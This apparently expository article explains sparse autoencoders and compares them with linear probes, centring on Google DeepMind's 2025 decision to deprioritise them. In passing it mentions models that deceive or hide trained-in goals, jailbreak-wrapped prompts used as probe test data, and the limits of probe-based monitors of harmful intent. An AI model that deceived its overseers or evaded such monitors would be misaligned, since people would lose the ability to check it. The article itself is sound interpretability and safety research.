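# Why safety researchers cut back on sparse autoencoders while other fields kept adopting them

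## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what did safety researchers want from it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to make that activity readable. The larger network might be a language model, an image model or a model of proteins. As it processes an input, it passes long lists of numbers from layer to layer, and most of those numbers have no obvious meaning on their own. The SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few items from a much larger set, and researchers hope to be able to name each item. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its inner workings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the family of methods that includes SAEs as the most popular of its kind in the field, and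 also lists the family's faults over a page or two.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model holds at one layer for one piece of input, such as a token (a word or part of a word), a patch of an image, or an amino acid. In Pythia-70M, a small open language model used in early SAE work, the vector has 512 entries. The obvious way to interpret the vector is one entry at a time. In many layers each entry is the output of one neuron, so if every neuron responded to a single concept, each entry would correspond to one concept.

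Some neurons do behave like this, such as those in the early layers of the image model InceptionV1 that respond to curves and little else. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic.

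The leading explanation is superposition. A space with 512 dimensions can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore store more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, in which the presence of one concept looks like a faint presence of others. If each concept is rare, two overlapping ones seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm.

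Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, in overlapping directions. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

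Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without it and found that neurons could still be polysemantic. They explained this with a model that has a single on-off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally common contexts. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires in only one context and about 0.7 if it fires in two, so minimising the loss makes the neuron polysemantic. This pushed the group towards leaving the model as it is and searching for the directions after training.

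### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE does that search. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of values z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices of learned numbers, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z is one latent. Many papers call it a "feature", but that word has several other meanings in the field. Each column of D is one latent's direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. The list z is usually much longer than x. Bricken and colleagues did most of their analysis on an SAE that split 512 neurons into 4,096 latents, and their largest SAE had 131,072. Training the SAE doesn't change the original model and needs no labels.

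With more directions than dimensions, endless combinations of latents rebuild the same activation. The loss function chooses among them:

L = ||x − x̂||² + λ||z||₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent values multiplied by λ, a constant the researcher sets. A larger λ means fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction.

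For example, an activation might have only two entries, x = (3, 4), and the dictionary three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with the offsets at zero. Setting the first latent to 3, the second to 4 and the third to zero rebuilds x exactly, with an L1 penalty of 7. Setting the third latent to 5 and the others to zero also rebuilds x exactly, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), but with a penalty of 5. Mixtures of the two solutions are also exact, with penalties between 5 and 7. Training therefore favours using the third latent alone, because that gives the smallest penalty. If (0.6, 0.8) is the direction in which the model stores "this text is in Arabic script", the SAE has isolated a concept that neither entry of x shows by itself.

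All three directions in the example have length 1. If the third direction were ten times as long, its latent could be ten times smaller, and the penalty would drop without any gain in sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) kept the lengths fixed to prevent this.

The L1 penalty also makes every active latent a little too small. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when the third latent is 4.5 instead of 5, because the error rises by 0.25 while the penalty falls by 0.5. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this with a TopK SAE, whose loss is the reconstruction error alone. Its encoder computes a value for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. If the encoder scores x against each direction by multiplying matching entries and adding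 the results, the three scores are 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1, it keeps only the 5, and the decoder returns (3, 4).

### Probes and steering on the same vector

The main alternative to the SAE in later sections is the linear probe, a much simpler method. The researcher starts with a concept and examples labeled for whether it is present. A standard fitting procedure then finds one set of weights that separates the two groups. If it finds weights (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 2, the probe scores x as 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 and classifies the concept as present. The weights don't have to match a direction in the SAE's dictionary. The labels could equally lead to (0.8, 0.6), for which this SAE has no latent. An SAE can be trained without labels or a concept chosen in advance, but somebody then has to work out what its latents track.

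Steering changes the vector instead of reading it. Adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to x gives (4.2, 5.6), so the later layers receive an activation in which the concept is stronger. Raising the SAE's third latent from 5 to 7 has the same effect, and setting it to zero removes the concept. The best-known demonstration came from the AI company Anthropic. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in a chatbot and used it to make a version that mentioned the bridge in every answer.

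### How researchers score an SAE

L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, and in the example it is 1. Explained variance compares the SAE's squared error with the squared error from always guessing the average activation. If the guess has a squared error of 10 and the SAE has 2, the explained variance is 80%. Designers want a low L0 and a high explained variance, but lowering L0 usually lowers explained variance too.

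An SAE can score well on both reconstruction and sparsity without having meaningful latents. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited latents, which could assign one to every possible activation and reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1, yet reveal no structure. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found a less extreme failure in a synthetic test with known features, where three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

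Researchers also test an SAE by putting its reconstruction into the model in place of the real activation and measuring how much worse the model's predictions get. Bricken and colleagues' latents preserved 79% of the layer's contribution, on a scale where deleting the layer's output counts as 0%. This scale makes reconstructions look better than they are. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 98.2% on a similar measure, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

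To label a latent, researchers mostly rely on auto-interpretation, which Cunningham and colleagues adopted from earlier work on neurons. They collect passages on which the latent is active and have a language model write a short description of what the passages share. The language model then uses only that description to predict how active the latent will be on other passages, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Among the first five latents in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning that the predictions tended to be lower when the latent was more active. On average, the latents scored higher than neurons, random directions and standard statistical decompositions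 in the early layers, but the lead shrank with depth and had nearly disappeared by the final layer.

Auto-interpretation tends to reward descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a description covering every use of "stop" still scores well. In an early progress update, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind considered the method useful but warned of systematic biases. Human ratings gave firmer evidence that latents are easier to interpret than neurons, though on a small sample. Bricken and colleagues had one of their own authors rate 162 neurons and latents without knowing which was which. The median rating was 0 for neurons, meaning he could not form even a hypothesis about them, and 12 for latents, on a scale where 8 already counted as quite interpretable.

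### From one layer to GPT-4

Two papers published within weeks of each other in autumn 2023 set off the wave of work on SAEs. Cunningham and colleagues studied small Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied a one-layer language model. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the method was extended to commercial models in 2024, when Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI applied it to GPT-4. Google DeepMind followed with Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Anthropic's largest dictionary had 34 million latents, of which about 22 million were dead, meaning that they had not activated once in 10 million tokens. OpenAI's largest had 16 million, of which 7% were dead.

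Investment in SAEs grew accordingly. In Google DeepMind's update, the interpretability team's two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic science on them. A later post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, called SAEs "the hot topic" of the field for the previous year and a half, and criticized how few papers in that time had compared them rigorously with standard baselines.

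### A complete list or a useful one

Safety researchers had two hopes for this work. The more ambitious was to get a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts. Elhage and colleagues explained in 2022 that such a list could help researchers be confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Nobody can test every input, but a full list of the parts from which a model builds its computations would let researchers make claims about all inputs at once. For example, they might show that no deception-related feature takes part in certain specified computations. They did not expect to find a model with no concept of deception, since any model that represents the world must also represent bad conduct. A full list might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

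For this purpose, every concept that matters needs a latent, and every latent has to track the concept it is named after. Early results gave reason to doubt that SAEs could meet these requirements. When Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, three did, and with 16,384, many more did. They conjectured that there is an ideal list of latents, which small SAEs summarise, but took no position on whether models are composed of such units. They wrote that the question they were "least able to answer" was how much of the layer their latents accounted for. The latents an SAE learns also depend on its training data. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on a language model's general training text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained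 on chats had them.

The more modest hope was for a partial list good enough to use. A decent approximation might be enough to debug a mysterious failure or to notice that a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, two examples given by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

If researchers need a complete list of a model's concepts, even one gap can make the list inadequate, because the missing concept may be the dangerous one. A partial list can be useful despite many gaps, as long as it does some job better or more efficiently than a linear probe or another simple method would.

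By March 2025 the Google DeepMind team had run that comparison on a task it cared about and had deprioritised SAE research. Researchers in computer vision, biology and applied machine learning kept adopting SAEs. The question is whether these researchers had found uses that the safety researchers missed, or had not yet run the tests that changed the safety researchers' minds.

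## What did Google DeepMind's team test, and what did it decide?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on SAEs but could not tell how good they were, because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an SAE's dictionary against. In *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*, published on 26 March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tested SAEs on a downstream task, meaning one that can be stated without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with hard problems such as detecting deception, SAEs should already let researchers do something that simpler methods could not.

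The team wanted a task that had an objective score, that other people cared about, and on which SAEs might have an advantage. It chose detecting prompts in which the user wants something harmful, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The team would have counted the result in favour of SAEs if they beat the baseline, or if they came close to it in a clearly different way.

### Why fewer latents might generalise better

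A linear probe learns from labelled examples, so nobody expected an SAE to beat it on prompts resembling those examples. The team hoped an SAE would do better than a probe on out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts, which come from a different source or take a different form.

Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn. Noise is an accident of the particular training examples, and a probe with enough data learns to ignore it. A spurious correlation holds throughout the training source but not elsewhere. For instance, if every harmful prompt in a collection were longer than every harmless one, length would predict the label perfectly there but fail on short harmful prompts from other sources. True signal predicts the label everywhere. With enough data to overcome noise, a probe's out-of-distribution performance depends on whether it has learned the true signal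 or the spurious correlations.

An ordinary linear probe is dense, meaning it puts a weight on every number in the activation, so it can add up many faint cues. A sparse probe can use only k latents. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger or violence, and that the SAE had a latent or a small cluster of latents for each. If so, the limit of k latents would push the probe towards those concepts and prevent it from adding up the faint cues. The sparse probe might do slightly worse on familiar prompts, but it should do better on unfamiliar ones.

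### The prompts and the probes

For training, the team used harmful requests from HarmBench and ordinary, harmless instructions from Alpaca, both public collections. The out-of-distribution (OOD) set combined harmful requests from AdvBench, Google DeepMind's own chat data, and a benchmark of toxic-sounding prompts that models often refuse by mistake.

The team then made both classes harder to recognise. It wrapped some harmful prompts in jailbreaks, texts meant to get a model past its refusals, and put some harmful-sounding text inside innocuous requests, such as counting the words. The team labelled each prompt by what the user wanted, regardless of whether the model would have refused. The training data used four jailbreaks and two innocuous requests, and the OOD set used two others of each. Where disguises differed in strength, the team put the weaker ones in the training data. In all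 there were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from the same distribution, and 3,850 OOD examples.

The probes read activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the instruction-tuned version of an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. That layer produces one activation vector per token, so the team had to reduce each prompt's many vectors to one. Taking each entry's highest value across the prompt worked best overall, but using only the vector from the token that ends the user's turn worked about as well. The team suspected that the model gathers information about the whole request at that token.

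To build a sparse probe, the researchers compared each latent's average activity on harmful and harmless training prompts, kept the k latents with the largest differences, and fitted a classifier to those alone. They tried k from 2 to 50 and also tested single latents. Choosing the latents by regression with an L1 penalty instead gave similar results.

The team also worried that its SAEs were at an unfair disadvantage, because the Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained on general text formatted as user prompts, not on the model's own conversations. So the researchers trained new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuned existing ones on it. Both approaches improved the probes by about the same amount, so the team used the fine-tuned SAEs in the main comparison.

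### The linear probe left almost nothing to gain

The team scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect on all three sets. The table also gives the loss when the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead.

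| What the linear probe reads | Training | Held-out, same distribution | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
| Reconstruction by the original SAE | 0.0009 lower | 0.0018 lower | 0.048 lower |
| Reconstruction by the fine-tuned SAE | 0.0013 lower | 0.0024 lower | 0.039 lower |

Single latents did clearly worse than the linear probe and could not fit even the training set, although the best latent from a fine-tuned SAE came close to the linear probe on the OOD set in some cases. With more latents, the sparse probes became nearly perfect on familiar prompts. Smith and colleagues write in their summary that a sparse probe needs about 20 latents to fit the training set, but in their detailed results they report that five or more largely close the gap to the linear probe. The sparse probes lost more accuracy than the linear probe when they moved to OOD prompts,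 the opposite of what the team had predicted.

Fine-tuning on chat data closed about half the gap. The team also tried resetting some of the latents before fine-tuning and adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data, but neither made a significant difference. The team found this curious and suggested that the setup might be too noisy to show differences between the variants.

The reconstruction results measure a different loss, because a linear probe on the reconstruction can use every latent at once and isn't limited to k of them. If the losses in the table are in AUROC, as the other scores are, the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction scored about 0.95 on OOD prompts. It would rank about 50 in every 1,000 pairs of prompts in the wrong order, compared with about one for the probe on raw activations. The loss was less than a twentieth as large on the kinds of prompt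 the probe trained on, so the SAE had apparently kept enough information to classify those prompts but dropped some that helped with the others. Fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of the OOD loss.

Smith and colleagues offered several explanations for why the sparse probes failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help a sparse probe. It may be a simple function of a few concepts, but the latents may track those concepts poorly, or the dictionary may lack some of them. The latents may also capture spurious correlations as well as they capture the true signal, in which case restricting a probe to a few latents would not favor the signal. The team guessed that several of these factors contributed. Better training could improve poor latents and add missing ones, but the first explanation would suggest a more basic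 problem with the method.

The team had expected harmful intent to be a difficult concept, so they were as surprised by how well the linear probe worked as by how poorly the SAEs did. They concluded that developers could probably already use linear probes to monitor for unsafe behaviour with little compute.

### The question-mark latent

SAEs did help with one part of the project, before the main comparison. The researchers looked for the latents that best separated early versions of the two training collections, and one of the best appeared to respond to question marks. They checked the prompts and found that only Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. A classifier could have scored well by checking for a question mark. The collections also had other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences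 before training the probes.

Unlike a probe, an SAE doesn't require researchers to choose what to look for, so it produced this useful result without anyone suspecting question marks in advance. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, unless they had read the data by hand. The method also works when no SAE exists for the model of interest, because the flaw is in the data and an SAE on any competent model can expose it.

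The clean-up probably made the SAEs look worse in the main experiment, because it removed a spurious correlation that the linear probe might otherwise have learned, and so raised the probe's score. SAEs may not have been necessary for the clean-up, though. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found similar flaws in datasets by simpler means, such as running a linear probe over a large body of ordinary text and reading the passages it scored highest. A probe that has learned to respond to question marks will give high scores to passages full of them.

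### What the team decided in March

The team deprioritised fundamental SAE research (understanding and improving SAEs themselves) "for the moment". It kept SAEs as a tool and said it might return to the research if it found an important and tractable direction or if the method's main faults became less severe. It planned to spend the time on other subjects, including comparisons between versions of a model, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering.

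Smith and colleagues thought that SAEs and related methods such as transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and might never do so. They speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs. In their view, the large investment had made most sense when people hoped that SAEs would make everything else in interpretability much easier. They still thought some work on SAEs was worthwhile, particularly on why they fail at downstream tasks, and were hopeful about using them to explore mysterious failures in models.

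The post also gives an example of the kind of work the team was setting aside. Some latents are active on more than a tenth of all tokens and often seem uninterpretable. A training penalty on L0 does not specifically discourage them, because it depends only on the average number of latents active per token. Two latents each active on 5% of tokens incur the same penalty as one active on 10% and one that is never active. The team added a term that grows with the square of a latent's frequency, and the very frequent latents largely disappeared, while reconstruction got slightly worse. Average auto-interpretation scores stayed level or rose when the team weighted each latent by how often it was active. But the team had not checked whether the new SAEs were better for steering or probing, so it could not say whether they were an improvement.

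### The account in December

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gave a longer explanation in December 2025. By then the team had given up complete reverse-engineering of models as its main goal. It preferred to choose a problem relevant to safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. The paper used SAEs as a case study of what had gone wrong before.

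The team blamed its own tactics for how little it learned in the first six months about whether SAEs could give a readable version of any activation. It had measured progress by how well an SAE reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. A perfect reconstruction would have been easy to interpret but seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew how much it helped to reduce the error without eliminating it. The team learned much more once it asked what SAEs could be used for, and it doubted that it could have reached any confident conclusion without tasks to test them on.

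By December the team's opinion of SAEs was more specific than in March. Google DeepMind calls them a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but says that researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it instead. The team's leader, Nanda (2025), makes the same distinction in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. SAEs were "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations nobody had expected, but they did worse than linear probes and steering vectors when researchers knew roughly which concept they wanted to detect or change. On this account, the team deprioritised the research because it judged that the benefits did not justify the amount of work the field was putting in.

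The best example of discovery in the December account comes from a project on why language models invent facts. The researchers found latents that activated on the names of people or things the model could recall facts about. Steering with those latents could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or say it didn't know when it could have answered. The researchers had not been looking for latents that control whether a model declines to answer, so the effect was a real test of their interpretation.

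The evidence that SAEs help with discovery is nevertheless weaker than the evidence that they do worse than linear probes. The team tested SAEs and probes on the same prompts, but it supports the claim about discovery with a handful of successes and no comparison with other ways of finding hypotheses. In one of those successes, researchers had to uncover a goal that others had trained into a model. The team notes that some solutions amounted to an elaborate search through the training documents, a few of which were obviously suspicious. One commenter on the March post thought it was still unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that do not need access to a model's activations.

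The team also mentions a result that doesn't fit the other half of its division. Nguyen and colleagues found that SAEs seemed better than probes at detecting personal data, a concept researchers can name in advance. But the SAE did worse than probes when all the data were in English.

### Was OOD probing a fair test?

A reader of the March post argued that the linear probe started with a large advantage. The encoder computes the latents from the activation alone, so the latents and the reconstruction cannot contain information that the activation lacks. They usually contain less, because the reconstruction is imperfect.

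The small dictionary from the earlier example, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), shows how this can happen. A TopK SAE with k = 1 gives the activations (3, 4) and (3.8, 3.4) the same value on the third latent, since 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 and 0.6 × 3.8 + 0.8 × 3.4 both equal 5, and it reconstructs both as (3, 4). A linear probe on the original activations with weights (0.8, −0.6) scores them 0 and 1, so it can separate them. No probe on the latents or the reconstruction can, because those are the same for both activations.

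The argument makes the result on familiar prompts unsurprising, but it doesn't establish what should happen on out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts. A classifier can generalise better with less information if the missing information is mostly spurious. The team hoped for this effect, which can occur in practice. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a probe on selected latents generalised better than a dense probe to disguised harmful requests.

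The same reader also objected that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the benchmarks. An SAE that captured the model's concept exactly would then lose points where the two concepts differ. The reader suggested using latents to predict what the model does, such as whether it will refuse a prompt, rather than how people label it.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, made a more general objection in an exchange with Neel Nanda. Nanda had said the experiment tested whether SAEs represent concepts crisply and decompose an activation completely. Marks replied that even a perfect SAE, with understandable latents and nothing missing, might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones. He thought the experiment tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which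 could be false however good the SAE is.

The question-mark latent supports his point. Even a perfect SAE would presumably have had a latent that detected question marks accurately. The team's procedure would have ranked that latent near the top because it separated the original training collections so well, and the sparse probe would then have failed on harmful questions. The procedure chose latents only by their statistics, without using anyone's understanding of what they represented.

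Marks thought a fairer test would let people use that understanding, by reading the latents and excluding those that shouldn't matter. He had worked on a method that does this, called SHIFT. It was tested on telling professors from nurses by their biographies, when every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman. SHIFT found the latents related to gender and removed their influence, which gave an accurate classifier without any biographies of male nurses or female professors. But in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks reports that deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training works about as well, which makes SHIFT's success somewhat less convincing.

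Smith and colleagues had in effect used human judgement too, when they read the question-mark latent and repaired the data. The repair helped both kinds of probe, so it did not count as an advantage for the SAE in the comparison. Marks's version of the test would matter most where such a repair is impossible. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, his longer piece on the subject, he gives the example of chest X-rays in which all the pneumonia cases come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another. A classifier may learn to recognise the hospital, and collecting better data could require moving sick patients. He expects standard machine learning to work better where researchers can collect good labelled data. Detecting harmful prompts with thousands of labelled examples closely fits that description.

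His objection is convincing for the sparse probes but weaker for the reconstruction result. An SAE that missed nothing would reproduce the activation exactly, so a probe on its reconstruction would match the linear probe. With the team's SAEs, the probe on the reconstruction fell short by 0.048. Some of that gap may have another cause, because many sets of weights fit the training data almost perfectly, and a small change in the input can lead the fitting procedure to a set that generalises worse. Still, the reconstruction result is the experiment's most direct evidence about the quality of the SAEs, and it counts against them.

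SAEs did worse on this task, but the experiment also left them almost no room to do better. The team had predicted that sparse probes would hold up where a dense probe failed, but the dense probe did not fail, scoring about 0.999.

Dense probes do fail in other setups. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models, using Alpaca and one of two collections of harmful questions. Every probe was at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources. On collections they had not been trained on, none recognised more than 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench or 44% of those in AdvBench. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases were often more than 95% accurate on the familiar prompts, so high accuracy there did not require detecting harm itself. Much of the probes' accuracy came from phrasing and trigger words. When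 Wang and colleagues replaced a prompt's harmful content with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, the probes still classified most of the results as harmful.

These findings don't invalidate the Google DeepMind score. Smith and colleagues had removed differences in formatting, and their data included harmless prompts that quoted harmful text, which makes trigger words a poor guide to whether a prompt is harmful. Wang and colleagues also used a different metric, accuracy, which depends on the score at which a probe starts to flag a prompt. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks prompts, so it can stay high when every score shifts and the old threshold no longer works. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes this problem in practice. Probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUROC when researchers moved them to successors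 of the original model, but a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. A near-perfect AUROC on one OOD set is therefore weaker evidence of a reliable monitor than it seems, and it doesn't show how SAEs would compare on data that a dense probe classifies less well.

Nanda based the decision on more than this experiment. He told Marks that several other attempts at downstream tasks had failed, that SAEs had known defects, such as missing concepts and latents that miss many examples of what they are supposed to track, and that the few successes were narrow, contrived or in discovery. His team disagreed about how much weight to give the probing result. He thought it mattered because safety researchers want to detect harmful intent, and he would have been content with an SAE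 that came close. Marks accepted many of these reasons but thought some should lower expectations of interpretability as a whole, since there is less need for any method that explains the model if a plain classifier does the job well.

The experiment shows only that when researchers can name a concept and have thousands of clean labelled examples of it, they have no reason to prefer these SAEs to a linear probe. Smith and colleagues said the probing results were disheartening but not enough on their own to justify the change of direction. The case for that change depends much more on whether SAEs also underperformed on other tasks, with other models and with data chosen to suit SAEs.

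## Did other tests on language models agree?

Several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods on language models between 2024 and 2026. On detecting concepts that researchers could name, their results agreed with Google DeepMind's and covered far more datasets. The first large test of steering was just as negative, but two later papers steered much better with the same family of SAEs by choosing the latents differently. Telling the model in a prompt what to write about still worked better.

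### 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, and whether a tweet expresses happiness. They read Gemma 2 9B's layer 20 activation at the last token of each prompt. They repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

They chose the latents for their SAE probes the same way Google DeepMind's team did, keeping 16 or 128. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including an ordinary linear probe, decision trees and small neural networks.

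Anyone who tries enough SAEs on the test data will find one that does well by luck. The researchers avoided this with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows", which imitates an engineer who has to pick a method before seeing the test data. The engineer trains all the baselines, keeps the one with the highest AUROC on a validation set, and records its AUROC on the test set. The engineer then repeats the process with SAE probes added to the baselines. The change in test AUROC measures how much the SAE probes helped.

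That change can be negative. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on validation and 0.88 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.86. The engineer picks the SAE probe for its higher validation score and ends up with a test score 0.02 lower than the baseline's.

With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had expected little improvement here and hoped for more in conditions where a dense probe is hard to train, so they cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. The procedure picked SAE probes on as many as 40 tasks, but they didn't meaningfully improve results on average at any setting. Because the validation labels were also wrong in the flipped-label test, the researchers compared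 one SAE probe directly with a linear probe there.

The fourth condition was distribution shift, which they tested on eight tasks with changes such as translating the prompts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The linear probe generalised better again. On one task, detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, a single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on the original English prompts and 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French, so it tracked the English phrase more than the idea of a living room.

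This experiment also addresses Marks's objection that a fair test would let somebody read the latents and discard the irrelevant ones. On three of the shifted tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the top eight latents by relevance, using their descriptions, and kept only the best. On two tasks this raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the probes had lost in the shift. The main problem was therefore that the relevant latents were too narrow, which counts against the SAEs themselves. However, three tasks and an automatic judge are weak evidence, and a person might have chosen better latents.

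### Wins that shrank against a better baseline

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Their probes used each latent's highest value across all tokens in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% when the SAE probes also used only the last token.

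The comparison was uneven because only the SAE probe now used the whole prompt. Anthropic's researchers had applied the same method to their baseline, taking the highest value of each activation entry across all tokens. Google DeepMind's team had good results with this on harmful prompts, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that it worked poorly on their datasets. They built a stronger baseline that learns two vectors, one to weight each token and one to read the concept from the weighted tokens. When both the SAE and the baseline could use either last-token or whole-prompt probes, the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%.

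Something similar happened when they used SAEs to look for mistakes in data. One latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text was active on many sentences labelled as grammatical in CoLA, a well-known collection of grammar judgements. Many of those labels were wrong. On a sample of 1,000 sentences, the combined votes of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. But an ordinary linear probe had also flagged mislabelled sentences.

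The single latent beat the linear probe by a wide margin on the sentences where the vote and the original labels disagreed, but this overstates its advantage. A probe trained on wrong labels learns to repeat some of them, while the latent's direction came from training without labels. Judged by the vote, the two were about equally accurate across all the sentences, so the latent must have made more mistakes than the probe on the correctly labelled ones. An SAE does have one advantage in this kind of work because it offers many separate latents to inspect, while a linear probe tends to reveal only the strongest pattern in the data.

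The researchers favoured the baselines by using layer 20 for every task because the baselines did best there. If the model represents some concept cleanly only at a different layer, this choice probably hurts a probe limited to a few latents more than a dense one. Using each method's best layer would have been fairer, though nobody knows how much it would have mattered. Kantamneni and colleagues also accept Marks's argument that even a perfect SAE might help a probe only a little, but that doesn't change the result for anybody who wants a detector now.

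### AxBench: 500 concepts to detect and steer

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering. It used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts were descriptions that an auto-interpretation system had given to Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly tracked it.

For each concept, a language model wrote 72 texts that expressed it, and the researchers paired these with 72 that didn't. The supervised methods learned from these examples. The simplest, difference in means, averages the activations for each group and subtracts the average without the concept from the average with it. If the averages are (3, 4) with the concept and (2, 2) without it, the steering vector is (1, 2). The researchers' own method, ReFT-r1, trains one vector for both detection and steering. LoRA and LoReFT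 fine-tune the model by training a small number of extra weights. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

A language model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, relevance to the user's request, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. A fluent, relevant response with no trace of the concept therefore scores 0, while one rated 1 for the concept and 2 for the rest scores 1.5. The table gives averages over the two models and their layers.

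| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT fine-tuning | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
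| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

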